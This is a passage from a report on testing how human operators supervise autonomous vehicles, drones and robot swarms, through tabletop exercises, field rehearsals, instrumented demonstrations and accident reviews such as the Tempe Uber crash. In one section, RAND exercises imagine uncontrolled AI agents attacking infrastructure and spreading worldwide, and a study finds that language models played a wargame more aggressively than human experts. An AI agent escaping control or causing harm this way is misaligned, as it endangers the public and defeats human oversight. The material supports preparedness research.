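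Models can also help a laboratory decide what to test. The queueing results suggest concentrating on three to six vehicles and staging several requests at once, since long waits occur when requests bunch together. They also suggest measuring early how long operators take to understand a new request, because one extra minute more than doubles the wait. A task-network model can identify the moments with the highest predicted workload, and Rowan's results are a reason to include a fault just after the automation changes mode. A language-model agent can try out a new screen and list possible problems for designers to check before they test it with participants, who are scarce. If operators miss faults with four vehicles, although the model predicted they would be busy only 60 per cent of the time, the laboratory should trust the operators' results and correct the model.

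## What can a tabletop exercise show?

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an unfolding event and the participants say how they would respond, without operating any equipment. The exercise brings together in one room the people an operator may have to deal with when a vehicle is in trouble, such as a fire captain, a police dispatcher and an off-duty manager. Computer models usually leave these people out, and in simulator tests, test staff play them from a script. A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and needs no simulator.

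### Seminars, walk-throughs and wargames

American emergency planners take their definitions from a federal manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It separates discussion-based exercises from operations-based ones, in which people respond in real time, for instance by calling in staff. Tabletop exercises are discussion-based, as are seminars, workshops and games. At a seminar, presenters explain a plan and the audience mostly listens. In a workshop, the group writes a document, such as a procedure or an agreement between two agencies. In a tabletop exercise, the group applies its existing plans to a scenario and works through the problems the facilitator raises.

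In the manual's sense, a game has rules and often two or more teams, and the players' decisions can affect the consequences. A wargame is a game with opposing sides, so someone is trying to defeat each plan. A tabletop is good enough for a fire, which doesn't adapt to the fire service's plans. But a discussion without an opponent would probably make it look too easy to defend a fleet of delivery robots against a hijacker, who would adapt.

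Staff can also walk through a written procedure line by line to check that each step makes sense and that they have what it requires. A tabletop exercise starts from an event instead, so participants may discover that no procedure covers it.

### From objective to repair

The organisers first decide what they want to find out. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists the objectives of a tabletop on AI security incidents held by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). One was to identify areas for improvement in incident response plans. Almost any discussion would meet that objective. A better one is to test whether the dispatcher can reach someone who is able to stop the vehicle, because the exercise can show that the dispatcher can't.

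Each participant should hold the role they represent. If a robotaxi company sends its public affairs manager in place of the night supervisor, the organisers learn only what the manager believes about the night shift. The organisers then write a scenario and a set of injects, which are new events or pieces of information that the facilitator introduces at set times. In larger exercises, they keep the injects in a master scenario events list.

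The facilitator keeps the discussion moving without supplying answers. The HSEEP manual calls for an experienced facilitator and for participants to be reminded that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment, since people who fear blame hide gaps. Note-takers record decisions, disagreements and unanswered questions, and evaluators compare these with criteria set beforehand. After an immediate discussion with the participants, the organisers write an after-action report with an improvement plan, which should give each fix an owner and a deadline. Someone then has to check that the fixes were made. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a review of 15 studies that mostly concern tabletops, highlights much the same points, from the scenario and the choice of participants to the follow-up.

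### A fire engine and a lost connection

Texas is tightening its robotaxi rules after vehicles blocked emergency crews and will require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A city might test such a plan with a tabletop exercise. In this invented example, the participants are two remote operators, their shift supervisor, a fire captain, an emergency dispatcher, a police sergeant and the city's traffic manager.

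The organisers set two criteria. The dispatcher must be able to reach someone at the company who knows the vehicle's state, without asking anyone in the room for the number. All seven participants must agree on who may have the vehicle moved by force. The scenario begins at 18:40 with a fire in a block of flats on a narrow street.

| Time | Inject | Gap it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 18:42 | The fire crew radios that a driverless taxi is standing across the only free lane. | Contact routes: the dispatcher has only the customer service number, or the company can't identify the vehicle from what the crew can see. |
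| 18:43 | The remote centre loses its connection to every vehicle in the district. The telephones still work. | Procedures: nobody has the job of telling the fire service that the company can no longer move the taxi. |
| 18:45 | The captain wants to push the taxi aside with the fire engine. A passenger is asleep in the back. | Authority: the captain, the sergeant and the supervisor each think that the decision is theirs, or somebody else's. |
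| 18:49 | The connection returns while a firefighter is leaning into the taxi. | Shared expectations: the fire crew believes that an open door keeps the taxi still, and the company's plan assumes that nobody is touching it. |

After the third inject, the facilitator stops the conversation and has everyone write down who may order the taxi to be moved. If four people name the captain, two the supervisor and one the sergeant, the second criterion has failed, and the note-taker has a record of the disagreement from before anyone began to argue. The question also arises outside the exercise. In the newspaper-style opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that remote operators need defined powers and that regulators should know how quickly someone can withdraw them.

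The fourth inject may be the most valuable because it can reveal a problem that neither organisation would find by rereading its own documents. The captain and the supervisor can each describe their own organisation's plan correctly, but the firefighter is still in danger because the two plans don't fit together.

Some of the fixes need a further test. The dispatcher can add the right phone number to the emergency system the same afternoon, but only a call at three in the morning shows whether anyone answers at that hour. The manual calls this kind of test, which covers a single function, a drill.

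### Rogue machines and cabinet ministers

The most detailed recent reports concern national crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

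The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, possibly around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they wanted a faster way to trace such attacks. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

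Participants unsurprisingly wanted to know who the attacker was, because the organisers had withheld this in the first turn. The finding that the country needs new capabilities and response plans is also unsurprising, because note-takers were there to record any that participants asked for or implied. Their list does not show whether these would help in a real attack. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because participants had to discover it themselves.

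The four groups had 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the last group. In the third group, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a range of views because the subject is so uncertain, which is a fair reason for the mixture. But an analyst who plays a cabinet secretary doesn't know from experience what the department could do by the next morning.

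RAND's European branch, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, ran a similar exercise with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

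Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is stronger evidence than most tabletop findings because it records what they did in the session, not what they predicted they would do. Other findings follow more closely from the script. For example, the officials were reluctant to act against a national champion, but the organisers had written a scenario in which the state had backed and funded the developer.

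CISA's tabletop exercise in June 2024 was the US federal government's first with private companies on AI security incidents, and brought together more than 50 experts for four hours. SecurityWeek reported that the agency planned to put the lessons into a playbook and then test it in a second tabletop. This sequence is sensible because the second group can check whether the first group's solutions work, at least in discussion.

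Comparable reports about individual vehicles and ships are harder to find. In the US Transportation Research Board's plan for a conference workshop, *402-AV / First Responders*, each table represents police, fire or ambulance services, and participants vote from that service's point of view on its most important gap with driverless vehicles. A software engineer may therefore vote as a firefighter. The votes would produce a useful list of topics for a tabletop exercise, but they would not test anybody's plan. For ships, Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson took professional rescue services through several emergencies on an uncrewed passenger ferry, including a fire and a lost link to shore. One problem they found was physical access, which people sitting around a table could easily overlook.

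### What talk leaves out

Participants in a tabletop exercise say what they would do but don't have to do it. A remote operator can say "I'd call the fire service" without finding the number, making the call or explaining the problem. On a real shift, the same operator may also have three other vehicles waiting and an alarm sounding. The discussion doesn't reproduce that workload, so it provides no evidence about reaction times or missed alarms.

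Tabletop exercises also don't reproduce the timing of real events. A facilitator can skip from one inject to the next and leave out the seven minutes on hold. In the RAND exercise, the scenario moved forward a week between the two halves of a two-hour session. Real officials would have had that week to gather information, but they would also have lost sleep. A decision that a group reaches in 20 minutes of calm discussion could take far longer in practice, or someone might have to make it alone in ten seconds.

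Rank affects what people are willing to say. If the fire captain's chief says that the crew would push the taxi aside, the captain is unlikely to mention that the crew has never practised it. It helps to collect written answers before the discussion, as in the invented exercise, and to ask the most junior person first. Neither step removes the problem, because the chief will still read the after-action report.

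A tabletop discussion cannot validate plans and procedures, although the HSEEP manual includes validation among the goals of a tabletop. If seven people agree that a plan would work, they have only failed to see a flaw in it, and they may all share the same mistaken belief about how the vehicle behaves.

### One group is one observation

The seven participants hear the same arguments and respond to one another, so for most purposes the group counts as one observation rather than seven. If 30 per cent of groups would expose a certain gap, the chance that at least one group exposes it is 76 per cent with four groups and 97 per cent with ten, by the same formula as for simulator crews. Repeating the session is therefore worthwhile. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the RAND series, used ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release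 of a virus designed with AI.

Repeating an exercise does not remove errors that every session shares, such as an unrealistic assumption in the scenario. RAND made small changes between its four runs on rogue AI agents to sharpen the discussion, which is good practice for finding problems but makes the groups harder to compare. Smith and colleagues say they need more runs before they can judge which policies would be best.

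People who run tabletop exercises reply, reasonably, that finding a missing procedure doesn't require statistics. If the dispatcher's list has no emergency number for the robotaxi company, the city should add one, however many dispatchers took part. The city would need a sample only if it wanted to know how many other towns have the same gap.

The reply works for findings that somebody can check outside the room, for example by looking at the dispatcher's list or reading the two organisations' plans side by side. Checking is worthwhile even when everyone agrees, because a participant may not know about a procedure that exists, or may remember one that the company withdrew last year. The reply doesn't apply to predictions, such as a captain's estimate that the crew would wait two minutes before pushing the taxi. Finding no gaps also doesn't show that none exist, because the exercise may have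 had the wrong scenario or the wrong people.

### Do exercises improve the real response?

Training researchers often sort outcomes into four levels: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. Kazim, Prashanth and colleagues (2025), in *Tabletop Exercises to Assess Prehospital Preparedness*, plan to use these levels in a review of tabletops in ambulance care. They describe two studies of learning, both with favourable results. In one, students scored higher on a knowledge test after a tabletop with a three-dimensional model than before it, and 96.9 per cent felt that they understood disaster medicine better. In the other, tabletop participants reported slightly more learning than those in full-scale exercises.

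Kazim and colleagues suggest that a low-stress discussion helps people understand, and perhaps it does. But a full-scale exercise also shows people what they can't do. Someone who spends an hour failing to reach the command post may report learning less than someone in a discussion, yet be better prepared because of that failure.

There is much less evidence about the third and fourth levels. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed health emergency exercises in general and found gains in knowledge, confidence and understanding of roles, but could not tell whether these improved the response to real emergencies, according to a summary by ASPR TRACIE, an information service of the US health department. Mahdi, Jafri and Allana (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, call such exercises an excellent tool, which seems to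 be more praise than the evidence supports, and in the next sentence ask for more rigorous evaluation of them.

Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, linked frequent exercises to better preparedness. Their study observed organisations but did not assign some to exercise more often, so better-prepared organisations may simply hold more exercises. A well-staffed hospital with a keen emergency planner is likely to hold more exercises, and to do better in an emergency even without them.

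*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* provides a rarer kind of evidence. It examines health services that had held exercises in the two months before a mass-casualty terrorist attack. Staff interviewed afterwards said that the exercises had exposed a few basic faults, which they fixed before the attack. They said this let them concentrate on getting blood to patients that night, which they believed had saved lives. It is plausible that fixing the faults improved the response, but the evidence comes from the recollections of people who had worked on both the exercises and the response, and there was no similar hospital without exercises for comparison.

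The staff credited the repairs, and a discussion that led to no repairs would not have helped them in the same way. A company's list of completed repairs is therefore better evidence of preparedness than the number of exercises it has held, though it is not evidence of how its operators perform. The two-month interval was also unusually short. The same exercises might have helped less after two years, because staff leave and memories fade.

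Cheap exercises may provide much of the benefit of expensive ones. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* compares large, realistic drills with a tabletop-style simulation of a disaster. It finds that the simulation has many of the same learning benefits, and produces similar time pressure and coordination problems, at much lower cost. The organisers of the fire-engine exercise could create similar time pressure by making participants wait in real time for each telephone call.

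### Language models as players

Senior officials are hard to recruit, so researchers have tried having language models play their parts. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same game to language models that simulated teams of players. The models and the experts broadly agreed in their decisions but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The team discussions that the models simulated were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions.

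Newer models may imitate a quarrel more convincingly. The simulated office workers in the workload study also gave nearly identical ratings, and this lack of variety matters here because a tabletop exercise depends on participants who disagree. A model that plays both the captain and the supervisor may give them the same understanding of what an open door does.

Organisers can still use a model before the session to suggest injects or look for contradictions between two written plans. In the fire-engine exercise, it might well show that the company's and the fire service's plans are based on different assumptions about the taxi. It can't reveal that the night supervisor has never seen the plan unless someone has written that down.

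## What do rehearsals and instrumented field demonstrations add?

Operational rehearsals and instrumented field demonstrations both include surroundings that simulators leave out. In a rehearsal, people carry out the tasks that participants in a tabletop exercise only describe. The staff who will run a service work a full shift with their own equipment and procedures before any customer depends on it. In an instrumented demonstration, the real system runs in the field while sensors and logs record both the machine and its operator.

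### A full shift before opening

Suppose a company plans to run 30 delivery robots overnight with two operators on duty. It rehearses with empty parcels from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. At the midnight shift change, an outgoing operator mentions a robot with a jammed lid but forgets to mention another that is waiting for a mechanic. At 2 a.m. the mechanic switches that robot off. The new operator sees a lost connection and spends 12 minutes looking for a network fault while three other robots wait for help.

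A simulator test would probably have missed this, because it would have started with a fresh crew and had no mechanic. Rehearsals are good at exposing problems that arise between people, such as a poor handover, a crowded radio channel, or a rota that leaves nobody to cover a break. A rehearsal can find them only if the company uses the staff who happen to be on the rota rather than its keenest volunteers, and observers don't help.

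Rehearsals also expose equipment problems that appear only at full scale. OFFSET, an American military research programme on swarms of small drones and ground robots, sent its teams into the field about every six months. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by one team, reports that an early exercise showed the team's network could not support a much larger swarm. The team was able to field bigger swarms in later exercises.

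Rare failures usually do not occur in a rehearsal. A fault that happens on one night in a thousand has a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a month of nightly rehearsals. The company can stage some faults, for example by cutting a robot's data link, but only those that are safe to cause on a real street.

### Running beside the old system

In shadow operation, the new system runs on live data while the old one still controls operations. A railway might give new control software to a second team, who watch the real trains and enter commands that don't reach them. Testers can then compare when each team noticed a broken signal. The shadow team experiences the real mix of quiet hours and sudden trouble, which is hard to script, and its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

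The method is much weaker at showing what would have happened if the shadow team had been in charge. If the shadow team decides to hold a train that the real controllers let through, its screens still show the results of the real controllers' decision, so nobody can see whether holding the train would have prevented a delay. The real controllers also fix problems that the shadow team missed. Shadow operation is therefore better for testing what people notice than how well they recover from trouble, and it can't test a takeover because the shadow team never controls the real system.

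### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

A company can also let new staff control the real machine while someone stands by to correct them. Vay, whose staff drive its shared cars from a distance, trained remote drivers on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car who could override them using the pedals or steering wheel. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 14,292 kilometres driven by 25 trainees between August 2023 and December 2024. Safety drivers stepped in 183 times, about once every 78 kilometres, because of something the trainee did or failed to do.

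Drivers improved quickly with experience, which the average does not show. Interventions were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience, who, for example, braked late for traffic signs or reacted impatiently to other road users. Harsh braking and steering also became less common with practice. This evidence helps determine how much training drivers need, and a simulator could not have provided it with the same confidence.

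The study is much weaker evidence that trained drivers are safe alone. To show that they need fewer than one intervention per 10,000 kilometres, they would have to drive about 30,000 kilometres without one, according to the rule of thumb for tests without failures. That is more than twice the distance in the study. The cars also drove only in daylight and dry weather, on roads with limits of up to 35 miles per hour. Adamy and Hans, who works for Vay, excluded interventions caused by technical failures or by other road users. That makes sense in a study of drivers' own errors, but a regulator would also want to know how a remote driver copes when the video freezes.

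### NATO's Unified Vision

Large military exercises often serve both as rehearsals and as trials of new equipment, and these purposes can conflict. In Unified Vision, a NATO exercise held every two years, teams from several countries practise collecting and sharing intelligence. The 2018 exercise took place in Germany from 11 to 26 June and was partly simulated. A NATO research group tried to evaluate its human factors, and *Unified Vision-Series of Military Exercise* (Stensrud, Haugen and Valaker, 2023) describes how difficult this was.

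The group's framework covered whether operators received complete and timely data, whether they trusted the systems and each other, and whether the teams formed a shared picture of events. The researchers interviewed and observed participants, and surveyed them before, during and after the exercise. Most of this evidence is opinion, and survey answers from one day may not apply to the next.

The exercise also produced a log of the tasks and requests that teams sent each other, which Stensrud and colleagues used to map who had asked whom for information. They estimate that the log covered 50 to 70 per cent of the teams' joint work. It left out face-to-face conversations and the sensor operators' voice and chat messages. Requests planned in advance largely followed the chain of command, while unplanned requests connected more of the teams. Stensrud and colleagues see this as a slight shift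 from a hierarchy to a network over time. But they compared different kinds of request, and unplanned requests may always cut across the hierarchy, so the teams may not have changed how they worked. The log also has no record of whether anyone understood the answers.

The main difficulty was that some participants had come to train and others to test new systems. If an operator is struggling, a trainer may bring in someone else so that the unit can finish the exercise, but a tester needs the same operator to continue. During the 2018 exercise, operators left, unplanned systems appeared and plans changed. The exercise's assessment team reported that participants had to use support systems that were unfit for the job and spent considerable time working around them. This finding is useful to whoever has to repair those systems. Because of these problems, though, the researchers could not tell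 whether a poor rating reflected bad software, a changed team or a flaw in the whole idea.

Stensrud and colleagues recommend checking new systems in a separate trial before the exercise and adding controlled experiments to the exercise itself, some of which could take place in simulation. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues present a testbed and a pilot study for a similar purpose. Researchers can use the testbed to study how to shift tasks between a person and a machine as workload, fatigue or trust changes.

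### What to record in the field

An instrumented demonstration can avoid some of the gaps in the Unified Vision log if its organisers decide beforehand what to record.

| Recording | What it helps to establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle position, mode and faults | What the operator had to deal with | The data stop when the link fails |
| The operator's screen | What the operator could have known | The screen may lag behind the vehicle |
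| Operator commands | Who did what, and when | Two operators may share one log |
| Gaze | Whether the operator looked at a warning | A headset may leave no room for an eye tracker |
| Heart rate and breathing | How the body responded | Stress and tiredness affect both |
| Speech | Who told the operator what | Wind and background noise drown it out |
| Workload ratings | How hard the work felt | Busy operators miss the question |
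| Observers' notes | What else was going on | Observers miss things too |

All these recordings need a common clock. Suppose a vehicle logs a fault at 14:00:00 and the operator's computer logs a stop command at 14:00:06, an apparent response time of six seconds. If the computer's clock is two seconds fast and the warning took three seconds to reach the screen, the operator actually responded in one second. Testers can set every device from the same time source and check that the clocks agree by using a flash and a beep that show up in all the recordings.

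OFFSET's final exercise shows that logs can be inaccurate or incomplete. On one day, a commander launched a swarm at 13:31, but data from the vehicles did not get through for several minutes, so in the log the first vehicles seem to take off at 13:36. On another day, two commanders shared the swarm, and the log did not record which of them gave each command.

Recording is easier in a simulator than in the field. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) describes a simulator study of delivery-drone pilots that combined wearable sensors, an eye tracker, simulator logs and video of the screen and the room. The pilots also rated their workload three and six minutes into each task. Field recording may be hardest once a military aircraft enters service. MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023), in *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem*, note that usually only test aircraft record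 detailed data about themselves, and that aircraft in service record too little even to trace many technical faults.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The final OFFSET exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commanders of one team's swarm. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional map of the town, and ordered tasks such as searching the outside of a building. The system could choose suitable vehicles for each task, and the vehicles found their own way. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play.

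The study had only two participants, who mostly took turns. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The team worked 20 shifts, and the researchers collected data in 12 of them. It rained on the first day of data collection, so four of those 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

The researchers estimated workload from a chest strap that measured heartbeat, breathing and posture, a microphone, and a noise meter. The calculation had four steps:

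1. Every five seconds, a program summarised the last 30 seconds of data from each sensor, including whether the values were rising or falling.
2. Separate neural networks turned these summaries into scores for mental, auditory, speech and physical workload.
3. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value from a computer model for visual workload.
4. The program combined the five scores with equal weight and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

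A workload estimate of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, equivalent to about 31 minutes in almost 17 hours. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. No estimates indicated underload. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!"

The longest overload came from faulty equipment rather than a large swarm. The mobile network kept failing while the commander was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. The other commander recalled a time when vehicle positions on the map were at least half a minute old, and said, "We were flying blind." This commander also felt overloaded when the automatic selection could not be trusted to tell real drones from simulated ones. The commander then had to pick each vehicle by hand, and a mistake could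 have launched a real drone close to the safety crew. A simulator study would be unlikely to include this problem, because all its drones would be simulated.

The answer "yes" also needs qualification. On the shift when important visitors came to watch, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but at least 12 of them were simulated. Simulated vehicles never got stuck in traffic jams above the launch area, so they gave the commander less to do than real ones. When the team set out 140 real vehicles two days later, two commanders shared the work. Other people also changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the computer that passed on the orders, and often told the commander which orders to give. A company estimating its staffing costs would have to count them all.

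The exercise also produced data for improving simulations. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams, 2023) used records of blocked vehicles to study the traffic jams, then used the mission plan to check whether simulation was a valid way to analyse them.

### What the workload estimates were worth

The shift with the highest share of overload was one of the hotel shifts. The commander had only 26 simulated vehicles, yet 9.5 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 7.7 per cent on the visitors' day. It is unclear whether the work was harder, because the chest strap was the only sensor that supplied usable data for that shift. The microphone was missing a part, so the researchers used the model's average for speech, as they did for vision. The noise meter had stopped recording because of a factory setting, so they replaced its readings with random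 values based on measurements from other days, which affected both the auditory and the mental score.

Using a fixed value for vision also hides extremes. The commander's job was largely visual, but the visual score stayed at its average however much there was to look at. The workload estimate may therefore have missed periods of overload. The absence of underload in the results is also less reassuring, because the visual score did not fall when the commander was only waiting.

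The neural networks were trained on data from a laboratory task in which one person supervised one simulated aircraft. Their training targets were values from IMPRINT, the modelling program that wrongly predicted the effects of automation and pace in Rowan's experiments, rather than measurements of workload. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), which uses IMPRINT in the same way, calls the program's values "pseudo ground truth". The overload threshold of 60 also matches IMPRINT's, and nobody had shown that swarm commanders begin to make mistakes at that level. The lower threshold of 25 is not firmly fixed either, since the study of delivery-drone pilots used 20.

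The commanders rated their own workload aloud about every ten minutes, which gives some check on the estimates. During the shift on the visitors' day, the two measures tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.57 across 13 ratings in the published figures. The commander gave the second-lowest rating of the shift in the minute when the average estimate was highest, at 60.6. The physical score for that minute was above 60, although the commander was moving far too little to explain it. Adams and colleagues attribute such scores to stress and tiredness, which raise heart rate and breathing. The ratings are an imperfect standard and there are only 13 of them, but they don't support the claim that the estimates tracked the commander's workload on that shift.

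The audience may also have changed the commander's behaviour. While the visitors watched, 16.2 per cent of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 4.7 per cent after they left. The commander reported the highest possible stress 15 minutes before the start. Commanders normally wait for blocked drones to free themselves, but this time the commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving. However, the plan for the visit was to launch everything at once and keep as many vehicles as possible in action, so the extra workload can't all be attributed to the audience.

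### Three displays in a car park

A smaller field trial can keep much of a laboratory's control. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people remotely drove a car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course, about 40 metres long, in a car park. Each person drove one lap with each of three displays, in an order that varied between participants. The first display showed video from three cameras. The second showed the surroundings from above as a cloud of points measured by a laser scanner, and the third combined a laser view from above with video from the front camera.

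With the combined display, participants reported a workload of 34.6 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX, significantly lower than with either of the other displays. They also finished faster, though this difference was barely significant. An earlier study had found that a view from above could make important features harder to spot, but its 150 participants watched without driving. Kuczma and colleagues argue that the disadvantage does not carry over to real driving.

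That may be right, but their combined display also differed from the laser-only display in its viewing angle, so the trial does not show which change helped. Most participants were students, and the average age was under 24. They sat beside the course and received video over a direct radio link that added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay, though the researchers did not measure the total delay. A remote driver who depends on a mobile network may face several times the delay of that link, and a different display could be best for that driver. The trial supports further work on the combined display, but it doesn't show that remote driving with it is safe.

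### Could it have failed?

A company that stages a demonstration usually wants to show that its system can work. The company can choose a calm day, a familiar route and its best operator, and start again if something breaks. This is honest as long as it claims only that the system worked under those conditions. A test, however, must be able to produce a result the company doesn't want, and a reader can look for several signs that it could.

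One question about a field demonstration is whether the organisers fixed the scenarios and pass marks beforehand. DARPA, the military research agency that ran the OFFSET programme, controlled much of the scenario and added surprises, including shifts shared with a rival team. This made the exercise much harder than a staged show. But the missions changed from shift to shift, and the study set no level of errors or overload at which its answer would have been "no" instead of "yes". Its main evidence is estimated workload, and it does not report how many hazards the commanders overlooked.

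A reader should also check whether any of the failures operators faced were planned. Markers around the town could disable OFFSET's robots, so the commanders had to deal with losses. The network and equipment faults happened by chance, which made the exercise realistic. But each commander faced different faults at different times, so the exercise doesn't show how reliably a commander would handle a lost data link. A planned interruption in every shift would have given results that could be compared across commanders.

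The report should account for every run, including those that went wrong. Adams and colleagues disclose their missing data, but some of it is from important moments. They collected no data on a shift in which one commander's equipment failed after a few minutes and the other commander took over, although this was a real, unplanned handover. By contrast, Stensrud, Valaker and Nummedal (2023), in *Exploring Human Autonomy Teaming Methods in Challenging Environments*, conclude from a "quick evaluation" of a Norwegian demonstrator that autonomy lets operators control several vessels at once. They don't report how many operators took part or how many runs failed, so readers can't tell whether the evaluation was a test.

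Finally, it matters who operated the system and who judged the result. Developers know which warnings to ignore and how to work around a fault, so their performance shows what is possible after years of practice. In the US Air Force, a separate organisation plans operational tests and reports the results independently of the manufacturers. OFFSET's workload study had no such separation, since two of its three authors worked for a company on the team that built the swarm, and Adams's university belonged to the same team. In a stricter test, a dozen soldiers from outside the project would train for as long as the army could realistically allow, and the testers would cut the data link without warning on every shift.

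## What can be learned from accidents, incident reports and operating logs?

Real operation produces failures that would be too dangerous to stage, and operators face them with no reason to expect a test. An event review studies such a failure afterwards, using the recordings, logs and memories that remain. The reviewer can't rerun the event and usually hears of it only because it ended badly.

### Reconstructing what the operator did

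Investigators usually begin by building a timeline. They collect times from the vehicle's recorder, video, phone records and radio, correct for differences between the clocks, and mark when the first sign of trouble appeared and when the operator acted. The gap between the two shows how long the operator took to respond, but not the reason for any delay.

Investigators then work out what the operator could see and know at each moment. The complete record contains information the operator didn't have, such as a sensor reading that never appeared on the screen. Investigators may visit the scene in the same lighting conditions, replay the displays, and read the procedures and training material.

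Interviews can reveal why people acted as they did. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method by interviewing fire commanders. The person first tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then helps to put it on a timeline, marks the points where things could have gone differently, and asks what the person noticed, expected to happen next and considered doing instead at each one. Finally, the interviewer asks what a beginner would have done, or what would have changed if the alarm had come a minute earlier. A remote operator might explain that she ignored a "path blocked" message because it had appeared forty times that week for parked vans, a reason no log would contain. But people forget, and they may have something to hide, so investigators check the account against the recordings wherever they can.

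Investigators can also look for similar events that ended well. If ten other operators ignored the same message that week and nothing happened, ignoring it was normal practice, and replacing the operator who had the accident won't prevent the next one.

### A test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, while an operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video from a camera that faced the operator:

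| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead. |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve. The pedestrian has just entered the left through lane. |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision and, by design, holds back the brakes for one second. |
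| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer. |

The operator had looked down at the same place repeatedly, for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, but she had put her personal phone there, and records from a video service showed that it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that the phone had been in a purse and that the tablet connected to the driving system had taken her attention. The tablet's log showed no input for the last 19 minutes.

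Video can also mislead. In the recordings from the front of the car, the pedestrian appears out of what looks like darkness only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could make out a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though this is a best case because the officer knew somebody would be there.

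The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the curve in the road, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. Test drivers in manufacturers' records took over in 1.14 seconds on average, which would have been fast enough. Participants in simulator studies averaged 2.72 seconds, which would have been fast enough only if they had noticed the pedestrian before the road straightened. The Board's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time therefore seems sound for a trained test driver, but less so for an ordinary driver.

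The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's supervision among the contributing factors. Uber recorded its operators on video but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept a record only when it found a violation, so the share of checks that found one is unknown. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance reward a few months before the crash.

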